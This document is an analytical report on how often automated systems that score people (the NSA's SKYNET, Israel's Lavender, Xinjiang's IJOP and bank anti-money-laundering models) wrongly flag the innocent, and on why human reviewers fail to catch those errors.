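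Another common measure, also used in the simulation of linked suspects, is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a random target outranks a random non-target, and it doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose the scores of targets and non-targets follow bell curves of the same width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.98, which most developers would consider very good. At a threshold that catches half of the targets, the software wrongly flags about 0.18% of everyone else. Precision is then 85% if 2% of people are targets, 2.6% if one person in 10,000 is a target, and about 0.3% for the 500 smugglers among 50 million people.

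A developer can get different precision figures from the same model by choosing whom to test it on. Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of targets than the population does, because developers don't want to waste confirmed cases, and precision measured on such a set will be too high. To predict how many innocent people a search will flag, the developer has to test it at the real base rate, on people whom nobody has labelled yet, and then investigate a random sample of those it flags to find out how many are innocent.

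## What is known about automated scoring of people in practice?

Public evidence about the scoring systems that governments and banks use falls well short of such a test. The evidence on an American intelligence program and an Israeli military one consists mainly of leaked slides and interviews with anonymous officers. A leaked list of detainees provides information about a Chinese police system, and the best-known results for payment networks come from artificial data.

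### SKYNET

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces June 2012 slides in which NSA staff described a search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. They had the phones of seven known couriers and wanted to find other phones used in a similar way. The software scanned about 55 million phones without following calls from known suspects, the kind of population-wide search that critics of data mining had attacked.

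The program described each phone by 80 features. Couriers, for example, moved between more cell towers than typical Pakistani phone users. A second presentation, which The Intercept published on the same day, lists other behaviour of interest in the wider SKYNET project: trips between particular cities, phones that only received calls, frequent changes of handset or SIM card, switching a phone off, and shared contacts.

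NSA's staff first averaged the couriers' features and ranked other phones by their closeness to that average, which worked badly. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. Finally, they added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The table applies each version's false-positive rate to all 55 million phones, with the threshold set to miss half of the couriers. The last column assumes that Pakistan had 100 couriers, an invented number.

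| Version | False-positive rate | Phones wrongly flagged | Precision with 100 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the known couriers | 20% | 11,000,000 | 0.0005% |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1.1% |

Even the last version would need more than 8,800 couriers in the country before most of its flags were right.

Grothoff and Porup (2016) wrote in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* that a rate of 0.008% could mislabel 15,000 people, a figure that has circulated since. They applied the rate to Pakistan's whole population, but the program scored only 55 million phones, which gives 4,400. Their figure of 99,000 for the program's earlier version is correct.

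These error rates are uncertain. NSA tested the program on 100,000 random phones, so a false-positive rate of 0.008% means that it wrongly flagged about eight of them. With so few errors to estimate from, the true number of wrongly flagged phones among 55 million could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The miss rate is even less certain because it is based on seven couriers. If the program missed four of the seven, the true miss rate could plausibly be as low as 18% or as high as 90%.

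Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that NSA's assessment was worthless if the agency had tested the model on the records used to train it. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) repeated the concern. According to the slides, NSA staff avoided this problem at least for the couriers by leaving out each one in turn, training the program on the others, and checking whether it could find the missing one. The slides do not show clearly whether NSA used the same random phones for both training and testing.

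Ball's other objections are harder to answer. Seven couriers are very few to train a model on, and the model will overlook terrorists who behave differently. Grothoff and Porup added that the seven came from a known cluster, while the ordinary phones were a small random sample of a huge network. A courier whose colleagues are in the training data is easier to find than one from an unrelated group.

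NSA also looked at the 500 phones with the highest scores. It was already monitoring 21 of them, compared with fewer than one expected by chance, and its staff took this as a sign that the approach was promising. The overlap shows that the scores agreed with NSA's existing suspicions, but not whether those suspicions were correct. It also doesn't explain why the other 479 phones scored highly.

One of the existing suspicions concerned Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. NSA thought the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was probably his. The slide named his employer and listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. Zaidan travelled to interview insurgents, so his phone records would have resembled a courier's. Grothoff and Porup criticised NSA for presenting this result as a success instead of questioning the model. An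 analyst who found Zaidan's name on a watchlist could easily have taken it as confirmation of the score, although the entry may have been based on the same travel and contacts.

Such a mistake could then have spread. The second presentation tells analysts to find phones that visited the same meeting places, check them for common contacts and shared handsets, and "repeat procedure with resulting selectors" (a selector here is a phone's identifying number). If the first selector belongs to a journalist, the next round will pick up the journalist's colleagues and sources. The presentation includes a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports, but it doesn't give the number of leads analysts rejected.

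George Danezis, a security researcher at University College London, told Grothoff and Porup that the model would mislabel fewer innocent people if NSA ran it only within two hops of known suspects. At a false-positive rate of 0.18%, it would wrongly flag about three of 1,600 such phones. NSA seems to have combined the model with hop counts, since one question in the second presentation is which travellers are "one or two hops" from other suspects.

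The headline claim that SKYNET may have killed thousands of people goes much further than the slides. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that the Guardian writer Martin Robbins questioned whether and how SKYNET's results influenced decisions to strike. The article says such analysis was much more likely to be one source of intelligence among several. Grothoff and Porup themselves acknowledged that they did not know what happened to people after the program flagged them.

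Their own figures suggest that a flag alone was not enough for a strike. Drones had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004, fewer than the 4,400 phones that even the best version would have wrongly flagged in a single scan. A high score could still have helped put someone on a target list. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, a judge dismissed a related lawsuit after the US government invoked state secrets, and the NSA did not answer questions about whether it still used the program.

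### Lavender

Several insiders have said that scores from Lavender, an Israeli military system, led directly to strikes. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI systems that generated targets. They said that in the first weeks of the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army bombed many of them in their homes.

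According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for them in the rest of the population. The fullest description of possible inputs comes from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) quotes the book's examples, which include changing phones every few months and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, a form of guilt by association over one hop. The book does not name Lavender, so these inputs are likely but unconfirmed.

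Human Rights Watch (2024) identified positive-unlabelled learning as Lavender's probable method, based on a presentation that a Unit 8200 officer gave in February 2023. In this method, a program receives data on some confirmed members of a group and on many people whose status is unknown, then looks for people who resemble the confirmed members. It works best when the confirmed members are typical of the whole group. That was doubtful in Gaza, because one officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, and most of the people Lavender marked were junior.

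Lavender's reported error rate of 10% comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff reviewed several hundred of its targets by hand and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The 10% is the share of flagged people who were misidentified, so the precision is 90%. If that rate held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 were wrongly flagged. After the check, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence for each person.

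Spread over Gaza's 2.3 million residents, 3,700 wrong flags would be a false-positive rate of about 0.16%, almost the same as the 0.18% of SKYNET's first random forest. The two programs differ so much in precision mainly because militants made up a far larger share of Gaza's population than couriers did of Pakistan's. (Among adult men alone, Lavender's false-positive rate would be several times higher.)

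But the 10% probably understates the errors in the longer lists. A senior officer, B., told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. The size of the list changed with the threshold, and 37,000 was its peak. Suppose the first 20,000 people were marked with 90% precision and a lower threshold added 17,000 more with 60% precision. The number of wrong flags would then be 8,800, although the original check had found nothing amiss. (These figures are invented.)

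The check also depended on who counted as a member of Hamas. A source who worked with the data science team said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. The program could therefore learn to treat a civilian's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy. If the reviewers used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly flagged.

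Lavender also sometimes flagged people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that a militant had once owned. B. said that most of its mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. If 90% of the people on a list were militants and 90% of those militants still had their phones, a strike that followed the phone would find the intended militant 81% of the time.

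Human review would have caught few of these errors. B. reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm from the voice that the target was a man, since the militants' armed wings had no women. This check could catch a phone passed to the target's wife but would miss one passed to his brother. At that rate, one person could approve all 37,000 targets in about 206 hours.

The harm went beyond the people Lavender marked. Two sources said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The 10% error rate does not count these civilian deaths, whether or not the mark was correct. The length of the list also affects the number of mistakes. In earlier wars, the list of people to be killed at home held a few dozen senior commanders, so even if half the names had been wrong, there would have been far fewer than 3,700 mistakes.

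The Israeli military rejects this account. In its *Response as Sent to the Guardian*, the IDF said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify every target. It also told +972 Magazine that it assesses each target individually.

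The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believed this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The second part concerns practice during the war, and the anonymous officers' accounts of that practice contradict the official rules. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the systems.

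Separate sources later confirmed to a writer in the London Review of Books that the army had used Lavender widely. In September 2026, the documentary *NAZA* presented testimony from 24 anonymous members of the Israeli military and intelligence services, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). In *The Real “NAZA”*, written for the media-watch group HonestReporting, O'Donoghue (2026) argues that the film is misleadingly edited and contains unsubstantiated allegations.

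These sources are not all independent. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the 2024 investigation, also co-directed the film, according to Abraham and Szor (2026) in *‘NAZA’*. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, discuss their legal and technical study of Lavender and cite journalists' investigations for the data it used. The evidence that Lavender existed and that officers relied on it is stronger than it was in 2024, but the 10% figure still comes from an internal check that the army has not published.

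Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza*, argues that more accurate targeting can make a larger campaign politically and legally easier, so the number of people wrongly killed may rise even as the share of errors falls. Halving the error rate while tripling the number of targets, for example, produces 50% more mistakes.

### Xinjiang's police platform

Police in Xinjiang, China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines records from checkpoints, phones, vehicles and officials' visits to people's homes. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the mobile app that officers use to receive the platform's instructions.

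Much of the app's logic consisted of simple rules. For example, if a car's driver was not its registered owner, the system directed an officer to investigate. Some rules were based on relationships, so the system could send officers to people whose relatives had got a new phone number, or had gone abroad and not returned within 30 days. The app showed which rules officials had written, but not how often those rules were wrong.

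A year later, Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, many of whom the platform had flagged. The stated reasons included religious practice, foreign travel and repeatedly switching off a phone. One woman, referred to as Ms. T, was on the list for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, on which Human Rights Watch later reached her sister.

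In that case the edge and the identity were both correct, but the rule wrongly treated a call from abroad as grounds for detention. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system had flagged most of the people for lawful, everyday behaviour, which contradicted the authorities' claims to target criminals precisely.

The list cannot provide an error rate because it contains only people the police detained. It leaves out anyone the platform flagged but the police then released, and everyone the platform never flagged. It also covers only one prefecture and gives only the reasons officials chose to write down.

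Another leaked document, a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, gives part of the missing total. It reported that the platform had identified 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training" and criminally detained another 706. China's embassy in London called the leaked documents a fabrication. If they are genuine, they link automated flags to detention more directly than the SKYNET slides link scores to strikes. They do not show how many of the 24,412 had done anything wrong, because the high rate of detention may only mean that officials seldom questioned a flag.

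### Banks and payment networks

Banks could measure errors more easily, because they can contact their customers and see what happens next. But they rarely share customer data, and each bank sees only its own part of a trail of transactions. Two projects at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, tested whether seeing more of the trail would help.

Project Aurora, which reported in 2023, created artificial payments within and between several countries and hid money-laundering networks among them. It compared rules that each bank applied alone with machine-learning models, including graph neural networks, that used links between banks. The BIS reported that analysing payments across banks could detect up to three times as much laundering and cut false positives by up to 80%.

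A system can produce far fewer false positives and still have low precision. Suppose 5 out of 100 alerts at a bank are correct. Removing 80% of the false alerts leaves 19 false ones, so precision rises from 5% to 21%. If the bank also caught three times as many launderers, precision would be 44%. Investigators would have much less work, but most of the customers they looked into would still be innocent.

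In Project Hertha, reported in 2025, the BIS and the Bank of England tested how much the operator of a payment system could add to banks' own checks. They used artificial data containing 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. With the operator's help, banks found 12% more illicit accounts than they did alone, and the gain was 26% for criminal patterns they had not seen before. If banks had been finding 50 of every 100 illicit accounts, a 12% gain would bring them to 56.

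In artificial data, unlike in real data, the designers know which accounts are criminal because they made them so. But they also decide how criminals and honest customers behave. If the simulated shops have more regular customers or fewer odd payments than real ones, shops will be easier to tell from mule accounts than they are in real data. The projects are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many real customers a bank would wrongly flag.

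Tests on real records have a different weakness. In *Finding Money Launderers Using Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Johannessen and Jullum trained a model on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, in a graph of about five million nodes. The labels came from past suspicions at the bank, so the test missed whatever the bank's investigators had missed. Li and colleagues' trial at Meituan came closer to testing new suspicions, because the published results count newly flagged customers separately from those who already had labels.

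Companies usually leave this distinction out of their announcements. HSBC has reported that a machine-learning system it developed with Google finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as its older rules while producing about 60% fewer alerts. Neither figure shows how many innocent customers are among the remaining alerts, and the bank, rather than a court, judged which activity was suspicious.

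Software firms now also sell language-model agents that read an alert, look up the customer's records, write a summary and recommend closing the case or passing it on. In 2025, Nasdaq Verafin, which sells fraud-detection software to banks, announced that its agent for sanctions alerts could reduce the work of reviewing them by more than 80%. That figure is the vendor's own measure of labour saved, and it doesn't show how often the agent is wrong to recommend closing an alert.

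The important error here is a wrongly closed alert, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 alerts, 500 of them correct, and closes 8,000, including 50 of the correct ones. If staff check a random 1% of the closed alerts, they will read 80 and have a 61% chance of finding no mistake at all. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, they would need to read nearly 480. (The figures are invented.)

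An agent can also carry an error from one case to the next. If it reads in the files that a bank once froze the account of a customer's supplier, it may cite the freeze as evidence against the customer without checking whether the bank later lifted it. Staff who see only the agent's summary may never learn that the freeze was a mistake. To test for this, a bank would have to give the agent pairs of cases that differ only in whether the files include the mistaken freeze, and compare its recommendations.

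### Comparing the evidence

| System | Scoring | Published figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET | Learned | 0.008% to 0.18% of ordinary phones wrongly flagged | NSA's test with seven couriers |
| Lavender | Learned | 10% of flagged people wrong | An internal army check, described by anonymous officers |
| IJOP | Largely rules in the app | 64% of people flagged in one week sent to "education and training" | A leaked police bulletin |
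| Aurora | Learned, compared with rules | Up to 80% fewer false positives | Artificial payments |
| Hertha | Payment-system analysis added to banks' checks | 12% more illicit accounts found | Artificial payments |

The percentages in the table measure different things, and the lowest does not belong to the most precise system. SKYNET's rates are shares of innocent phones, Lavender's is a share of the people flagged, and the figure for Xinjiang is a rate of punishment. The figures for Aurora and Hertha are improvements over a starting point.

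The sources also have different biases. NSA's staff and the banks' suppliers had reasons to present their work favourably, while officers who speak to a journalist may be those most troubled by what they did. The slides and the leaked bulletin have the advantage of being written for colleagues rather than the public. Anyone can check the answers on artificial data, but the scores don't affect any real person's account.

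These figures count wrong flags, detentions or extra detections as if every case were separate, so they don't measure how errors spread. Measuring that would require recording which earlier flag, record or label contributed to each new score, then counting how many later flags would disappear if that earlier item were withdrawn. The NSA's instruction to repeat the search with each new set of phones shows why this count matters, but the slides do not report it.

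## Why do human reviewers miss these errors?

The NSA's slides on SKYNET included a "human in the loop", and the Israeli military said that analysts must verify every target independently. These safeguards work only if the reviewer can tell whether a flag is sound.

Suppose an analyst opens the file on H, a customer of the takeaway restaurant. The screen shows H's phone number, the score of 0.91, and a chart linking the delivery rider, marked as a smuggler, to the takeaway and the takeaway to H. The analyst has to judge whether this chain is a good reason to suspect H. The table lists errors that could have produced the chain.

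| Error | How it looks on the chart |
|---|---|
| A hub that nobody removed | A node with far more lines than its neighbours |
| A false merge | One person with two people's contacts, often still a normal number |
| A wrong seed or label | The same marking that a real smuggler would have |
| A phone number that has changed hands | A line to the wrong person, which looks like any other line |
| A missing record | Nothing at all |

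Of these errors, only the hub stands out on the link chart. Software draws the chart from the same records that contain the errors, so an analyst could study it for an hour without finding the others. If the police cleared someone on the chart last month but the correction never reached this database, the chart doesn't show that anything is missing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a search for cues, and its first condition for success is that the person monitoring can detect the relevant ones.

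*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared visible and hidden errors. The 36 participants had at least basic programming skills, and each received six short tasks, which an AI coding agent carried out. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the check, which participants knew covered only basic functions.

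People readily noticed the visible errors but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were hardly more confident when they succeeded. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had caught the error. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair.

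A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. When a hidden error came right after a visible one, they caught it 12 times out of 24. With one correct task in between, they caught it once out of 11 times. The second figure comes from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. An analyst who spots a voicemail number in the morning may therefore be no more alert to a false merge in the afternoon.

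Programmers can also run doubtful code to see what it does, but analysts have no such test for a chain of contacts. People reviewing flags may well catch fewer than 39% of hidden errors as a result.

### Following the machine's advice

Automation bias can make a reviewer accept even a visible error. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for this bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile in a military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each aircraft from a short list of its features. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

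People with the least background in AI changed their answer after the AI's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with a little knowledge overrate the technology. But the percentages include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure how much the AI influenced people, not how often it misled them. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice questions, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

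Future army officers followed wrong AI advice less often than comparable members of the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier trials with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. Because the advice was right in many of those trials, the researchers also used a statistical model to estimate the rates for trials with wrong advice only, which were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

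Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, answering 77% of practice questions correctly, compared with 52% for the other group. A gap remained after the model adjusted for this, but the two surveys were three years apart, and many people became used to AI in that time.

The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make too much distrust far more common than too much trust. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, although the researchers meant to count only those in which it contradicted the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets had five easier trials each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, which makes about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the published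 total of 516. A cadet who sensibly kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected the advice.

Human resources and banking professionals did not catch a biased AI in a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The study recruited 1,411 of these professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third had no AI, a third had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

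According to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants followed a biased AI's advice as often as a fair one's, in 55% of cases. With only two applicants to choose from, a coin toss would agree with most recommendations about half the time. The participants were therefore not obeying blindly, but a reviewer who overrules a machine at random corrects few of its mistakes.

Whether reviewers correct an error also depends on how much work the correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer of the mistakes when a correction took extra work. In many offices, an analyst can confirm a flag with one click but has to write a justification to dismiss it.

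Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, and the studies that did find bias under these conditions found much less of it. Experienced investigators may therefore be less prone to automation bias, provided that their employers do not judge them mainly by how many flags they clear in a day.

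### When the thing to find is rare

Reviewers also miss errors simply because they seldom see them. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. When targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and become less willing to report a target, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images. Training does not remove the effect, which earlier experiments cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found in radiologists and airport screeners.

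Reviewers can miss whichever kind of case is rare in their queue. If 5 of every 100 alerts at a bank are correct, staff get used to closing alerts and may close one on a real money launderer. If 90 of every 100 flags are correct, as the Israeli army's internal check suggested for Lavender, an officer gets used to confirming flags and may confirm one on an innocent person.

Better software can therefore make reviewers worse at catching the mistakes that remain. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 flags are wrong and reviewers miss 7% of them, so that 35 wrong flags get through. New software cuts the wrong flags to 10, but reviewers now miss 30%, and three get through. That is still a great improvement. But anyone who expected reviewers to stay as alert as before would have predicted fewer than one. (The miss rates are Wolfe's, and nobody has shown that they apply to flags.)

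*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) is the nearest test in computer security. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. An attack was significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, although each participant at that rate faced only about three attacks. The participants were not security analysts, and there is much less evidence about analysts. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which provides a set of real alarms for research on analysts, notes that few quantitative experiments have studied their performance and that often more than 95% of the alarms from intrusion-detection systems are false.

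Results from simulated tasks may not carry over to real analysts. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* points out that one common task presents alarms at a fixed rate, while a real analyst would notice if alarms came as fast at 2 a.m. on Christmas Day as on a working morning. The tendency to miss rare targets may also disappear when the targets are easy to see. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find this tendency, even in novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Reviewers may therefore still spot obvious hubs even when they are rare.

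Checking whether two photographs show the same person is closer to looking for a false merge. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed people 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which showed two different people. Participants judged each pair first on their own and then with help from face-recognition software. One group of 54 saw the software's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch".

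The software's help improved both groups' ability to tell matches from mismatches about equally. But those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match", so they missed more of the 16 mismatches. They also became as confident about pairs that were difficult for the software as about easy ones. A file that lists two records as belonging to one person, without showing how close the match was, could affect an analyst in the same way. The software made no mistakes in the experiment, so the results cannot show how often people catch them.

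Rarity can also mislead people who reason about a single flag. The detective who took a likelihood ratio of 900 for the odds of guilt made this mistake, known as base-rate neglect. Someone who has closed a thousand false alerts has probably learnt to avoid it. It seems more likely later in the process, when a police officer or magistrate who sees one flag a year reads that the program wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people. There is little direct evidence about how investigators handle such figures.

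### Do explanations help fraud analysts?

If reviewers blindly trust a bare score, an explanation of the score might help. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the most realistic test of this idea. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real card payments to an online shop, about 15% of which were fraudulent. The shop's software had rated most of the payments too risky to approve but not risky enough to refuse. The analysts could approve a payment, decline it, or pass it to a senior colleague.

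The reviewers judged 500 payments under each of seven conditions. The explanations listed the six characteristics that most raised or lowered the score, as calculated by one of three standard methods. Two further conditions used sham explanations, which listed either characteristics chosen at random or obviously irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the time stamp.

| What the analysts saw | Average time (seconds) | Frauds caught | Honest payments wrongly stopped | Revenue lost through mistakes |
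|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 79.2 | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.3 | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 67.3 | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 65.6 | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME explanation | 57.7 | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| Score and random explanation | 56.3 | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant explanation | 62.2 | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

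The score helped analysts work faster and stop fewer honest customers, but the revenue lost hardly changed because missed frauds cost the shop more. Most of the time saved seems to have come from sending fewer payments to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each referral as ten extra minutes, and referrals fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, which alone would save 22 of the 28 seconds. But fewer referrals also mean fewer chances for somebody to phone the customer and discover a mistake.

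The explanations made analysts slower, with no significant change in revenue lost or in any measure of accuracy. Analysts caught a smaller share of frauds with the explanations, but each condition included only about 75 frauds, so a drop of ten points could be chance. Analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with the real explanations.

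*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021), an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, found that explanations made them more accurate. In that experiment, half the payments were fraudulent, and mistakes counted equally whatever the item's price. The later design is more convincing because it matches the analysts' real work. However, it still has only three analysts, and they always saw the explanations last, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison.

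These explanations concerned single payments, not links between people. For graph models, software can highlight the part of the graph that contributed most to a score. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) measured how much the highlighted parts overlapped with known laundering patterns, using five payments for each type of pattern. This measurement does not show how analysts use the explanations.

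Even a perfectly accurate explanation of a score can leave the reviewer with the wrong conclusion. For customer H, it would highlight the path through the takeaway to the rider, which produced the score of 0.91. But the rider's label is wrong, and the highlighting might make the reviewer more confident in that label.

Research on how people read network diagrams has not filled this gap. *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (2026) reports that charts of dots and lines are still the most common kind, and cites an earlier finding that analysts struggle to learn the many operations their software offers. In *Does This Have a Particular Meaning?* (2024), four people at a British university marked what they found meaningful or confusing in six diagrams. A sample that small can suggest where people go wrong, but not how often. Researchers do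 not seem to have published an experiment in which investigators had to find a false merge or a wrong seed planted in a chart.

### Two reviewers and one file

An agency may ask a second reviewer to check the first one's work. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of wrong flags. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of wrong flags. But the file usually contains the first reviewer's conclusion, so the second may not judge the flag independently.

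| How the second reviewer works | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Wrong flags that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every flag afresh, with unrelated mistakes | 30% | 9% |
| Copies the first reviewer half the time | 65% | 19.5% |
| Always copies the first reviewer | 100% | 30% |

The second reviewer has a miss rate of 30% in every row, so an audit of each person's work would find no difference. In general, if r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, the share of wrong flags that both miss is

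0.09 + 0.21r

The result could be below 9% if each reviewer were good at finding what the other tends to miss, which would make r negative.

Reviewers who never see each other's notes can still miss the same errors. Suppose that 25 of every 100 wrong flags come from a hidden mistake, such as a false merge, that no reviewer could detect from the file. Each of two reviewers misses those 25 and five of the 75 visible errors, or 30 in all. Even if their misses among the visible errors are unrelated, both will miss all 25 hidden errors and, on average, about 0.3 of the visible ones. Adding the second reviewer therefore lowers the share of errors missed from 30% to about 25%, and a third or fourth would lower it very little further.

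The next person to read the file cannot see this dependence. The first analyst writes that H has links to a known smuggler. The second agrees, and a detective then reads that two analysts have confirmed the suspicion, when all of it comes from one wrong label on the rider. Rahinah Ibrahim's cancelled visa could have misled officials in the same way.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that dependence is common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues had two people search together for rare targets, the number found did not increase. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports that people who read medical scans rely too heavily on a computer's marks, particularly when the marks appear before they have made their own judgement. An analyst who sees the score first on opening a file is in the same position.

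Human and software errors can also be correlated. An earlier face-matching study that Mueller and colleagues cite found that people and software tend to misjudge the same pairs of faces. If software mistakes one man for another because they have the same name and similar records, the analyst who checks its output will probably make the same mistake.

### When do reviewers improve on the machine?

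A reviewer also makes new mistakes by dismissing correct flags. Let a be the share of the machine's flags that are correct, c the share of wrong flags that the reviewer dismisses, and w the share of correct flags that the reviewer dismisses by mistake. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if

(1 − a)c > aw

If 90% of flags are correct and the reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones, review adds more errors than it removes once the reviewer dismisses more than 4.4% of the correct ones. If only 5% of flags are correct, the same reviewer reduces the total number of errors even if they dismiss every correct flag. Both calculations treat the two kinds of error as equally bad. Where a wrong flag can lead to someone's death, a reviewer who wrongly dismisses several correct flags for each innocent person spared may still be well worth having.

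People often fall short of this standard when the software is good. In the earlier face-matching study, most participants did better with accurate software than without it, but the average participant using it was far less accurate than the software alone. Participants missed its errors and overturned many of its correct decisions, although they knew exactly how accurate it was.

Reviewers do better when they can check the machine's answer for themselves. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched for a letter T among Ls, using boxes meant to mark it. The boxes improved their performance even when only half were in the right place, because anyone could look inside a box and see whether it held a T. The study compared them with people who had no help, so it shows that a poor machine can assist a person, but not that the assisted person outperforms a good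 machine.

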